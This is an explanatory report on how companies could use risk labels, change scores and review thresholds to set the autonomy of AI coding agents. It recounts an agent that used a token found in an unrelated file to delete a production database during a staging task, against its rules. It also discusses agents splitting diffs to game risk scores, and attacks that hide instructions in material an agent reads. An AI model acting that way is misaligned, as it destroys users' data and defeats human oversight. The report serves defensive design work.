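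Keeping a separate record for each agent or type of job has better support, because agents differ so much in how often people revert their work. RADAR already requires each runbook to go 60 days without an incident, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many diffs the runbook lands. A runbook limited to 10 diffs a day lands at most 600 in that time. If its diffs were as risky as Meta's average diff in 2023, it would still have a 36% chance of causing no incidents. A runbook that lands 2,000 a day would have 120,000 diffs without an incident, enough to suggest an incident rate below one in 40,000 if failures were independent. A company should probably restart the count when the model behind the agent changes. Adams and colleagues don't report how many incidents the 60-day requirement prevented.

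Scoring related changes together would remove the advantage of splitting them, since the three parts of the bug fix would again score 0.38 once joined. Mockus and Weiss scored changes in groups in 2000, though not to prevent gaming of the score. A gate would need a reliable record of which changes belong to the same task. There seems to be no published test of this method on agents.

Caps on volume limit the damage even when the score is wrong. If someone notices a repeated error after two days, a job capped at 10 changes a day has landed at most 20 faulty ones, while a job capped at 2,000 could have landed 4,000. This example is only arithmetic, and Adams and colleagues don't separate the effect of RADAR's caps from that of its other checks. If a hundred jobs use the same model, each with a cap of 10, they could still land 1,000 copies of one error in a day, so a company would also need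 a cap on the combined changes from all jobs that share a model.

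## How reliable are risk labels given to a task when it is planned?

An agent can lower a change's risk score by splitting the diff or rewording the commit message, but it usually can't alter a label that someone gave the task before the agent started. Companies labelled planned work by risk long before they had agents, often following ITIL, a widely used set of guidelines for running IT services. Most of the evidence on these labels therefore comes from changes made by people.

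### The labels in use

| Label | Who or what sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approved task type | The company, once for the whole type | RADAR's runbook for deleting unused code |
| Standard change | An approver, in advance, for a routine procedure | Renewing a security certificate |
| Questionnaire rating | The person requesting the change | The Royal Bank of Canada's risk questionnaire |
| Rule-based score | A program, from the fields of a ticket | ING's score from 0 to 100 |
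| Author rule | The company, according to who or what writes the change | PyTorch's automatic approval for maintainers |

A standard change is a routine procedure that a company approves once so that its teams can repeat it without asking again. Other changes need individual approval, and a company may send the riskier ones to a change advisory board, which reviews planned changes from many teams.

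The weakness of pre-approval is that nobody examines the particular change. Kapel and colleagues describe a monthly infrastructure patch at ING, the kind of work a company might pre-approve, that caused an incident users noticed. Cloudflare's engineers had also used their kill switch several times without trouble before the December 2025 outage.

None of the studies described here reports how often standard changes fail. The nearest evidence comes from the Royal Bank of Canada's risk model, which shows that the "standard change" label is informative at that bank, at least. The model's most useful input was whether a request was a standard change. This contributed nearly three times as much as the next input, whether the bank counted the application among its "crown jewels". Arulpragasam and colleagues don't say whether the label raised or lowered the score, but standard changes were presumably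 safer.

### Ratings by requesters and by fixed rules

The same bank's questionnaire catches only about a third as many dangerous requests as the model does. Such questionnaires typically score a change on how much it affects, how well the team has tested it and whether the team can reverse it, then add up the scores. Arulpragasam and colleagues point out that requesters may not know which other applications depend on theirs. Requesters who know the scoring rules can also shape their answers to get a low rating.

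Timing alone can't explain the questionnaire's poor result, because the model also runs before the change, using information the bank already had. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Arulpragasam and colleagues don't report how many harmless requests the questionnaire flagged. It may have caught fewer bad requests partly because it flagged fewer requests overall.

ING uses a program to score the risk of a change instead of relying on the requester's opinion. Its rules combine signs that the change may fail, such as a complex deployment, with signs that failure would have serious consequences, such as a critical service or a difficult recovery. A score of 60 or more means high risk. In a two-month test, only 4% of the changes with high scores caused a serious incident, compared with 2.4% of all changes over the year. The score's AUC was 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected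 from guessing.

Kapel and colleagues then trained models on past tickets, using information available at the same stage. The models reached AUCs of 0.60 to 0.71. The ticket's written descriptions had the most influence in their preferred model, so planners had been supplying useful information that the fixed rules didn't capture.

The paper puts more emphasis on weighted recall, which was 56% for the existing score and 91% for the preferred model. But harmless changes dominate weighted recall, just as they dominate accuracy, so the AUC is a better guide.

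### When "low-risk" changes cause most of the trouble

*Look Before You Leap!* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) reports that a "substantial percentage" of major production issues at Walmart came from planned changes that requesters had labelled low-risk. Experts often didn't review these changes at all. The percentage is confidential, but even a high percentage wouldn't prove the label was useless.

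In Walmart's training data, 540 of 600,000 changes (0.09%) caused a major issue. The table applies that rate to 100,000 changes, with an invented split between the labels.

| Label | Changes | Major issues | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 95,000 | 57 | 0.06% |
| High risk | 5,000 | 33 | 0.66% |

Here, a high-risk change is 11 times as likely to cause a major issue as a low-risk one, yet 63% of these issues come from changes labeled low-risk. The label is informative, but a low-risk label doesn't justify skipping all checks.

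Risk labels can also seem less accurate than they are because people act on them. If approvers examine high-risk changes closely and prevent some failures, the labels will appear to have overstated the risk. This may have lowered the AUC of ING's score, since approvers see the score before they decide.

Walmart stopped relying on requesters' risk labels and began using a model based on the request's text, the requester's answers and the team's record. In validation, the model flagged 79% of the risky changes and 9% of the harmless ones. At Walmart's volume of 60,000 requests a week, those rates would mean flagging about 43 of 54 risky changes and about 5,500 harmless ones. Gupta and colleagues report that major issues per 10,000 requests fell by around 85% between January and July 2021, but they had no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed.

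### Do approval boards reduce failures?

DORA, a research programme on software delivery, found no evidence that more formal review by people outside the team was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes a similar result from the book *Accelerate*, based on surveys from 2014 to 2017. Approval by an outside manager or board correlated with slower releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the failure rate.

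These correlations can't rule out a benefit from the boards. Companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards, which would make the boards look less effective than they are. Octopus Deploy also has a commercial interest, since it sells software for automating releases. Still, there is good reason to doubt that a typical approver can spot a dangerous change. At the Royal Bank of Canada, about four approvers see each request, and a review takes 10 minutes on average. In that time an approver may have to check dependencies, past incidents and supporting evidence in several tools.

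### How much does seeing the code add?

*Anticipating Bugs* offers the most direct comparison of early and late predictions, covering about 10,000 tickets from two Apache projects, HBase and Hive. The researchers predicted which tickets would lead to a commit that introduced a bug, using only the information available at each of three moments. They reported the average improvement in AUC over guessing, which the table converts into an approximate AUC by assuming that guessing scores 0.5.

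| When the prediction was made | HBase: gain | HBase: AUC | Hive: gain | Hive: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a developer was assigned | 25% | 0.63 | 30% | 0.65 |
| After assignment, before the first commit | 37% | 0.69 | 43% | 0.72 |
| After the last commit | 67% | 0.84 | 76% | 0.88 |

A new ticket gives some indication of risk, but most of the improvement in prediction came after developers had written the code. The best early predictor was the ticket's type, such as bug fix or new feature. Once the code existed, the number of added lines was roughly three to six times as informative as the type had been earlier.

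These figures may overstate the advantage of seeing the code. If the bug labels come from SZZ, the algorithm has more lines to trace in a larger commit, so line counts would predict the labels better than they predict real bugs. Most of the tickets also led to bugs, a far higher share than is normal for production incidents.

The study tested trained models with up to 72 inputs. It didn't test whether a person choosing "low", "medium" or "high" from a menu would do better or worse than the models did with a new ticket.

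### Developers rating their own changes

The largest study of such human ratings, *An Industrial Study on the Risk of Software Changes* (Shihab, Hassan and colleagues, 2012), used a year of data on more than 450 developers in over 60 teams from Research In Motion, the company behind the BlackBerry phone. When developers submitted a change, they could mark it as risky, meaning it needed extra attention such as careful review or more testing. The rating was optional, and developers rated over 7,000 changes, about 40% of those they submitted.

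The developers had already written the code, so the study is only indirect evidence about labels given during planning. Someone labelling a ticket knows less about the eventual change and would probably find its risk harder to judge.

Everyone received the same definition of "risky" but applied it differently. Teams working on application code rarely marked a change as risky unless it was large. The user-interface team marked changes of any size if they might affect other code. Shihab and colleagues measured the disagreement by trying to predict the ratings:

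| Information in the model | Variation in ratings explained | Risky ratings found |
|---|---|---|
| 23 facts about the change | 4.4% | 59.4% |
| The same facts and the team's name | 14.2% | 67.5% |
| The same facts and the developer's name | 32.6% | 77.5% |

Knowing who gave the rating therefore helped a great deal. Adding hundreds of names to a model always makes it fit its training data better, but the last column comes from changes the model hadn't trained on, so the improvement is real. Developers' ratings may have differed partly because some worked on riskier code, and not only because they judged risk differently. No two people rated the same change, so the study can't separate these explanations.

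The best predictors of a risky rating were the number of lines and separate blocks of code added, how often earlier changes to the files had been bug fixes, the number of linked bug reports, and the developer's experience. These factors predict what developers considered risky, which isn't the same as what failed. When Shihab and colleagues modelled which changes introduced bugs, only the number of added lines remained important.

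Of the changes that developers marked "not risky", 3.1% introduced a bug. Shihab and colleagues found this encouraging, but the figure is hard to interpret because the rate for all changes is confidential. A rate of 3.1% would be less than a quarter below an overall rate of 4%, but more than two-thirds below an overall rate of 10%.

The "not risky" label was wrong most often for changes that depended on other changes. Of the "not risky" changes that introduced bugs, 70.8% had related changes, compared with 7.4% of those that didn't introduce bugs. Since 3.1% of all "not risky" changes introduced bugs, a "not risky" change introduced a bug about 23% of the time if it had related changes and about 1% of the time if it had none.

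This is a bad sign for labelling agents' tickets one by one, because an agent can easily turn one task into several linked diffs. A company could ignore the "not risky" label whenever a change has related changes. In this study, that rule would have sent about 9% of the changes labelled "not risky" for closer review, including about 71% of those that introduced bugs.

### A staging task that deleted production data

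On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Most of what is known about the agent's behaviour comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an account by the company's founder, Crane.

Crane writes that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single command to the cloud provider, Railway, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

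Crane also quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation without a reliable record of what led to its choice. According to Crane, the agent made the deletion even though both Cursor's built-in instructions and his company's own rules told it not to run destructive commands unless asked.

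Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted and that his newest recoverable backup was three months old. Abdelwahab, however, says that Railway offered narrower tokens, though the setup process didn't make the choice obvious, and that it kept separate backups offsite.

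Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware quotes Crane confirming this on 27 April. By then, according to Crane, customers had arrived at rental businesses on Saturday morning to find that the businesses had no record of their bookings. He said he spent that day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The task's planning-time label would very probably have been low-risk, since the work was routine and confined to staging. A diff-based score would also have missed the deletion, because there was no diff to score. Railway can collect proposed infrastructure changes into a reviewable diff, and its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent's direct command bypassed both.

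A gate that examined the command itself would have had a better chance. The operation's name, "volumeDelete", was a clear warning, but the volume's identifier didn't show whether the volume held production data. To estimate the blast radius, the gate would have had to look up which service used the volume and where its backups were. Requiring a person to approve every deletion of stored data would have been simpler and needed no score.

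Each gate would have to run on Railway's side or keep the token out of the agent's reach. Otherwise, an agent that finds a valid token can send the command without passing through the gate.

### Amazon and rules about who wrote the change

Some companies consider labelling changes by author, so that AI-assisted work gets more scrutiny. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon planned such a rule in March 2026, after outages on its shopping site. The rule would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement.

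Amazon said in a statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

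Internal documents reported by the press give AI a larger role. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report about a document prepared for a meeting on the outages. According to that report, the document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but the reference was removed before the meeting. Without the incident records, outsiders can't tell whether Amazon removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

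NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review their changes and use a formal documentation and approval tool. The reset may be compatible with Amazon's denial, because a rule for critical systems can apply to every change, made with or without AI.

The two rules would catch different changes. If Amazon's account is right, a rule for AI-written code would have missed the one incident that involved AI, because a person acted on the tool's advice. NDTV also reports that an outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders after someone deployed a production change without formal approval. Requiring more sign-offs would have helped there only if the system had blocked changes that lacked them.

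A list of critical systems is a crude estimate of blast radius, but it works even when nobody knows who wrote a change. Rules based on authorship need that information, which is often missing because many agents commit under a person's name. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after an earlier incident in its cloud division, which it attributed to a misconfigured access role. That rule also depends on what a change can reach, and it applies to both people and agents.

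### What labels are good for

A task's description can reveal the intention behind a change, which a diff often can't. A diff shows that a tax rate will rise from 20% to 21%, but a reviewer needs the ticket to know whether the company wanted 21%. Shihab and colleagues give the example of changing a program's autosave interval from 30 seconds to a minute. The edit is tiny and may contain no bug, yet a user whose computer crashes could lose twice as much work. A planner may also know that a sale starts tomorrow, or that an important customer is about to test a feature.

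Early labels leave more time to act. Gupta and colleagues note that later predictions are more precise but less useful, because fewer ways to reduce the risk remain. For example, a company can assign a customer database migration to a person before an agent spends hours on it or receives any credentials. It can also ask for a better rollback plan while the plan is still easy to change.

A label takes only seconds to choose, so even modest accuracy is worthwhile. But developers in the 2012 study left about 60% of their changes unrated when the field was optional. A company that relies on labels to set agents' permissions has to decide how to treat a blank one, and assuming it means "low" would be careless.

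Approval also makes someone responsible. At ING, a product owner must accept the risks of every change released to production, and at least two people must review the change. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in 2025, requires financial companies to assess and approve changes in a controlled way. A bank may therefore need a recorded assessment and a named approver even where the approver's judgement does little to improve the prediction of risk.

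A label can also set a boundary for the agent's work. Labeling the PocketOS task as a staging task did not predict the damage well, but it did specify where the agent was supposed to work. A program that compared each command's target with that label, and could look up which environment a volume belonged to, could have detected the mismatch and stopped the deletion.

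## How could risk signals set an agent's autonomy level?

A score or label affects what an agent may do only if a company has a rule for acting on it. The simplest rule compares the cost of reviewing a change with the loss the review is likely to prevent.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Suppose a review costs *c* and catches a fraction *e* of faults. A change has a fault probability *p*, and a fault would cost *L*. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the company pays *c* and still expects to lose (1 − *e*)*pL*, because the reviewer misses some faults. The review is therefore worth its cost when

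**e × p × L > c**

or, put another way, when the fault probability is above *c* / (*eL*).

A hypothetical review costs $100 and catches half of all faults. If a fault would cost $50,000, the threshold for review is a fault probability of 100 / (0.5 × 50,000), or 0.4%. If it would cost $5 million, the threshold is 0.004%. Meta's average diff in 2023 had a 0.17% chance of causing an incident, so by this rule it would need a review if a fault would cost $5 million but not if it would cost $50,000. Even with ordinary review, the half of diffs that Meta's best 2024 model scored as safest had an incident rate of about 0.04%, ten times the lower threshold.

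*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the standard version of this rule, which assumes that a review prevents the whole loss, making the threshold *c*/*L*. If reviewers catch only half of the faults, the threshold doubles, so a company with poor reviewers should request fewer reviews. It should also try to find out why they miss faults. One possible reason is that they see too many requests, which leads people to approve mechanically.

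The formula for the threshold also depends on how reviews fail. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) assumes that a reviewed item has a fixed error probability *r*, however safe it was before the review. A review is then worth its cost only when *p* is above *r* + *c*/*L*. If *r* is 0.1% and a fault would cost $5 million, the threshold is 0.102%, about 25 times the earlier figure. This version suits reviewers who sometimes introduce faults, for example by asking for a rewrite. The two formulas differ most for the safest changes, which are the ones a company would consider leaving to an agent.

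The length of a review can also vary with risk. *Queue & AI* (2026) models the chance that a fault escapes review as falling exponentially with review time, with each minute costing more when other work is waiting. Suppose a ten-minute review catches half of the faults, each minute costs $10 and an escaped fault costs $50,000. The best review then lasts about 18 minutes for a change with a 1% fault probability and 28 minutes for one with 2%. Each doubling of the probability adds ten minutes, and below about 0.3% no review is worthwhile. If a backlog doubles the cost of a minute, every review should be ten minutes shorter and the cut-off rises to about 0.6%.

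### Why the costs should stay out of the prompt

A company could give a language model a proposed change and the consequences of accepting or rejecting it, then let the model decide. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 720 AI-written patches, two for each of 360 software issues. One patch in each pair had passed its tests and the other had failed. Four models estimated the chance that each patch would fail and chose whether to accept it.

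In one version of the prompt, accepting a bad patch was as harmful as rejecting a good one. In another it was ten times as harmful, which lowers the threshold for rejection from 50% to 9.1%. The patch was the same in both, so the estimated probability should not have changed, but it moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Some of that was ordinary variation between runs. When the prompt contained the threshold, Mistral's model gave exactly that number as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases, compared with none of the 80 matching cases without it.

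At the higher penalty, the four models' decisions gave losses of 1.4 to 3.7 per issue, worse than the loss of 1 from rejecting every patch. Applying the higher penalty in ordinary code to the probabilities from the equal-penalty prompt reduced the losses to between 1.0 and 1.1. This is a good reason to ask a model only for the probability and keep the threshold in a program.

However, it didn't make the scores accurate enough to use. At the higher cost, a system that combined each model's estimate with one from a second model approved no patches. Half of the patches in the test were bad, so the evidence for a patch had to be strong before its risk fell below 9.1%. Real changes fail much less often. The four models, which included GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, are also behind the best ones of late 2026. A company could repeat the test on its own changes fairly cheaply.

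### How many changes does it take to show safety?

Before a company waives review for a type of change, it needs evidence that the probability of a fault in such a change is below the threshold. If the true probability is *p*, the chance that *n* independent changes all turn out to be free of faults is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The company can be 95% confident that the probability is below *p* once that chance falls to 5%, which takes about 3/*p* changes without a fault. The table assumes the same $100 review and a team whose agents make 50 such changes a day.

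| Loss from a fault | Threshold | Changes without a failure | Time at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.4% | 750 | 15 days |
| $500,000 | 0.04% | 7,500 | 5 months |
| $5 million | 0.004% | 75,000 | 4 years |

A single failure raises the first requirement to about 1,190 changes and the last to about 119,000, and correlated failures raise them further. Vercel's upper bound of 0.6%, from 671 unreviewed changes without a revert, would be slightly too high for even the $50,000 limit.

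Adams and colleagues don't say how many diffs a RADAR runbook must land before its clean record counts. By this calculation, the number should rise with the damage the runbook's changes could do. A runbook that edits test files might qualify within weeks, while one that edits payment code might never land enough diffs.

Limiting the loss from the most expensive faults is usually easier than proving that those faults are rare. If a staged rollout cut a $5 million loss to $50,000, the company would need 750 clean changes instead of 75,000.

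### Approval before the change or review afterwards?

The rule so far only determines whether a person should look at a change. A company also has to decide whether that person should approve it beforehand or review it afterwards. The choice depends on how much of the damage the company can still prevent once the change is live.

Let *s* be the share of the loss that the company can avoid if a reviewer finds the fault after the change is applied, and let *d* be the cost of delaying the change for approval. A later review is worthwhile when *e* × *s* × *p* × *L* exceeds *c*. Prior approval is better than a later review when *e* × (1 − *s*) × *p* × *L* exceeds *d*.

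Suppose a change has a 1% fault probability and a potential loss of $50,000, and a review beforehand would prevent $250 of the $500 expected loss. If the change is to a setting that the company can quickly restore, *s* might be 0.9, and a later review would prevent $225. Approval beforehand would prevent only $25 more, which is less than the $60 cost of waiting for it, so the agent should apply the change and have someone review it later. If the change is an email to customers, *s* is close to zero and a later review would prevent almost nothing, so the agent should wait for approval, which costs $160 in total. At a fault probability of 0.1%, neither review would be worthwhile and the agent could act alone.

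This calculation never produces the most restrictive level, at which the agent can only propose changes. A company would choose that level when it doesn't want the agent to hold the credentials. It might also require approval for a change that could cause a loss it couldn't survive, even if the expected loss is small.

### The NetOps formula and its gate

Bilal and colleagues propose a different way to score a change to a network:

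**risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)**

Novelty is how much the change differs from changes known to be safe. Coverage is how thoroughly the tests exercise the lines and behaviour that the change affects. If the change edits a setting that no test uses, passing tests are no help, however many there are. The company chooses the weights α, β and γ.

The agent may apply a change only if the change complies with policy, passes verification (for example, a check that no traffic would loop) and has a risk score below the limit for the agent's autonomy level. A low risk score can't make up for a policy violation or failed verification.

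The gate is more convincing than the formula. Two invented changes illustrate why, with each input scored from 0 to 1 and weighted equally.

| | Routine update to a global firewall list | New script for one internal dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Blast radius | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Novelty | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Missing coverage | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted sum** | **0.4** | **0.6** |
| Fault probability | 0.1% | 20% |
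| Loss from a fault | $5 million | $500 |
| **Expected loss** | **$5,000** | **$100** |

With a limit of 0.5, the weighted sum would stop the script and let the firewall update through. Comparing expected losses would reverse both decisions, because a $100 review that catches half of the faults would prevent $2,500 of expected loss from the firewall update and $50 from the script.

Different weights can fix this pair but not the general problem. If blast radius has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, the firewall update scores 0.82 and the script 0.18. But every change with the maximum blast radius now scores at least 0.8, including one with a fault probability of one in ten million and an expected loss of 50 cents. In a sum, a large blast radius adds the same amount whether a fault is likely or almost impossible.

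Logarithms solve the problem, because log(*p* × *L*) = log *p* + log *L*. An equally weighted sum therefore ranks changes correctly if its inputs are the logarithms of the probability and the loss. Bilal and colleagues don't specify a scale for blast radius, and they describe their equations as a conceptual vocabulary that needs calibrating. Novelty and missing coverage would also have to predict faults, which a company can check only against its own incidents. At Meta, diffs to files with better test coverage were more likely to cause incidents, so the sign of γ is uncertain.

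Other frameworks try to stop a sum or an average from hiding one serious risk. *AURA* (2025) adds a measure of how unevenly the risk is spread, so that one dangerous component still stands out when the average is low. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including blast radius and reversibility, and a single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, even if the other eleven ratings are 1s and the average is only 1.17. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) brings in a person in any of three cases: the situation is too rare in past data, the next step is too uncertain, or too much money is at stake.

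Adding up risks can also make the total depend on things that hardly matter. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) caps how much an agent's tools can add to its score, so that a long list of tools can't by itself move the agent to a higher tier.

Rules that use the worst rating are safer than rules that average the ratings, but they don't account for probability. An agent that can take even one irreversible action therefore stays in the top risk tier, even when it is only correcting spelling mistakes.

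### Labels, scores and ceilings

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a design, based only on labels, for agents that manage software running on many machines. The agent may read anything. It may modify things freely in development, but must notify someone of modifications in staging and get approval for those in production. It needs approval to delete anything in development or staging, and it may not delete anything in production. Each approval covers one exact command and expires. All commands pass through a gateway that the agent can't bypass, which would have mattered in the PocketOS deletion. But every production edit needs the same approval, whether it changes a caption or a tax rate.

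*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) comes close to the opposite design. A small language model reads the task, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed action, then gives probabilities for "execute", "ask" and "refuse". If "refuse" is the most likely, the agent can't proceed. Otherwise, it proceeds when the probability of "execute", as a share of "execute" and "ask" together, reaches a threshold. In tests, the model let through 5% of the actions it should have asked about and raised needless questions on 5% of the actions that didn't need one. For an email service not in its training data, the figures were 8% and 16%. The correct answers came from language models and the researchers' own checks, so they reflect judgements about risk rather than observed damage.

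The threshold that gave the fewest errors was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Minimizing total errors gives a needless question the same weight as a wrongly executed action, so a company would want a threshold above 0.78 for its password manager if one leaked password does more harm than many interruptions. Setting the guard's threshold therefore still requires information about the service, and a label is a simple way to supply it.

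A third design uses the label as a ceiling and lets the score only lower the agent's autonomy:

**autonomy level = the stricter of the label's level and the score's level**

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that fixed rules forbid some actions outright and that a risk score determine only whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or logging. RADAR also works roughly this way, since a runbook has to qualify before its diffs' scores matter.

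The following three invented changes go through each design, with a $100 review that catches half of the faults and no cost for delay:

- A task to remove an unused report has a low-risk label, but the diff also deletes a database index that the checkout page needs. The score correctly puts the fault probability at 0.5% and the loss at $1 million.
- A maintenance task on the payment service has a high-risk label, but the diff only adds a test. The score correctly puts the probability at 0.1% and the loss at $2,000.
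- A task to raise the refund limit has a high-risk label. The dependency map lacks a script that pays refunds overnight, so the score puts the probability at 0.1% and the loss at $20,000. The true figures are 2% and $500,000.

The table shows what each design would do and the expected cost, including both the review and the remaining faults.

| Change | Label alone | Score alone | Label as ceiling |
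|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the report | Acts alone: $5,000 | Needs approval: $2,600 | Needs approval: $2,600 |
| Add the payment test | Needs approval: $101 | Acts alone: $2 | Needs approval: $101 |
| Raise the refund limit | Needs approval: $5,100 | Acts alone: $10,000 | Needs approval: $5,100 |
| Total | $10,201 | $12,602 | $7,801 |

The ceiling does best here because the label and the score make different mistakes, and it sends a change to a person if either one indicates a need for review. Compared with the score alone, it wastes $99 on the payment test but saves $4,900 on the refund limit. It therefore saves money overall unless there are 50 or more harmless changes like the payment test for each one like the refund limit. A company that labels most of its work high-risk could easily exceed that ratio.

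A ceiling also limits what an agent can gain by making its score look better. It can't help when the label and the score are both wrong. A ceiling that never moves will also hold back agents that have become reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements according to an agent's demonstrated performance instead of fixing its autonomy level in advance. A company could raise the ceiling for one type of task after enough clean changes, using the numbers in the sample-size table, and lower it after a failure.

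### What would a fair test look like?

Three invented changes can't settle which design is best in practice. A company that already labels tasks and scores changes could compare the two methods as follows:

1. A planner labels each task before the agent starts, and a program scores the finished change. Nobody revises either one later.
2. Each method selects changes for review until it has used the same amount of reviewers' time. If many tasks share a label, the company picks among them at random.
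3. Reviewers check every change that either method selected, without seeing the label or the score. The company counts the faults they find and any that appear later, and estimates what each fault would have cost.
4. Reviewers also check a random sample of the changes that neither method selected.

The equal budget matters because a threshold can change a method's results as much as its accuracy does. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a risk score at two settings that ranked agents' tool calls equally well. One setting caught 2% of the malicious calls and blocked no harmless ones, while the other caught 24% and blocked 15% of the harmless ones. A company that compared a strict label with a lenient score would mostly be measuring the difference in strictness.

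Only changes that one method selects and the other does not can show which method finds more faults. Suppose each method selects 10,000 of 100,000 changes, and both select 5,000 of the same ones. That leaves 5,000 that only the label selected and 5,000 that only the score selected. If 0.5% of the first group and 1% of the second are faulty, reviewers and later incidents would reveal up to 25 faults in the first and 50 in the second, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

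Weighting faults by their cost can reverse the result. If a label flags nine faults costing $10,000 each but misses one costing $2 million, it has caught 90% of the faults but only 4% of the loss. The weighted result would then depend on a single fault, so the company should also report the unweighted count.

The random sample is meant to show how much both methods miss. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food-benefit payments. When AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect and people reviewed only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions met their error target. When people also gave some unflagged cases an ordinary review, 25 met it. Better detection can't entirely replace those reviews, because the AI can't detect some types of error.

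In the example above, 85,000 changes would remain unselected. If reviewers checked 1% of them and caught half of the faults in that sample, each fault they found would represent about 200 faults. Finding three would suggest 600 missed faults, but the true number could plausibly be between 120 and 1,750. Sampling more heavily among changes with a large blast radius would give a better estimate of the loss.

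### Has anyone run this test?

No published study appears to have compared planning-time labels with change-based scores on the same agent changes, with the same review budget and real losses. Chen and colleagues criticise rules that apply to whole categories of action, but they didn't test one. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) compares a system that adjusts its checks to each task's risk with one that checks everything and one that checks nothing, but not with one that relies on a fixed label.

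*STARS* comes closest. Zhang and colleagues compared a fixed rating of each tool, based on details such as its permissions and origin, with a score that also used the request and the agent's earlier steps. They counted how many of the 45 tool calls rated riskiest by each method, out of 450 (10%), were in fact high-risk. They did this for familiar kinds of attack and for one kind missing from the training data, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

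| Method | Familiar cases: high-risk calls among the 45 | New kind of attack: high-risk calls among the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8 | 16 |
| Fixed rating of the tool | 9 | 4 |
| Existing tool scanner | 7 | 19 |
| Score using the context | 8 | 24 |
| Rating and score combined | 9 | 25 |

On familiar cases, none of the methods was much better than chance. The context clearly helped with the new attack, where the simple rating did far worse than chance. The scanner also ignores the context and is probably a fairer comparison than the simple rating. The score beat the scanner by about five calls out of 45.

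This is only indirect evidence about task labels, because the ratings described tools rather than planned tasks and the risks came from attackers rather than ordinary mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also built the cases from templates and language-model rewrites, so a "high-risk" call is a type they thought an agent should not carry out, not one that had caused damage.
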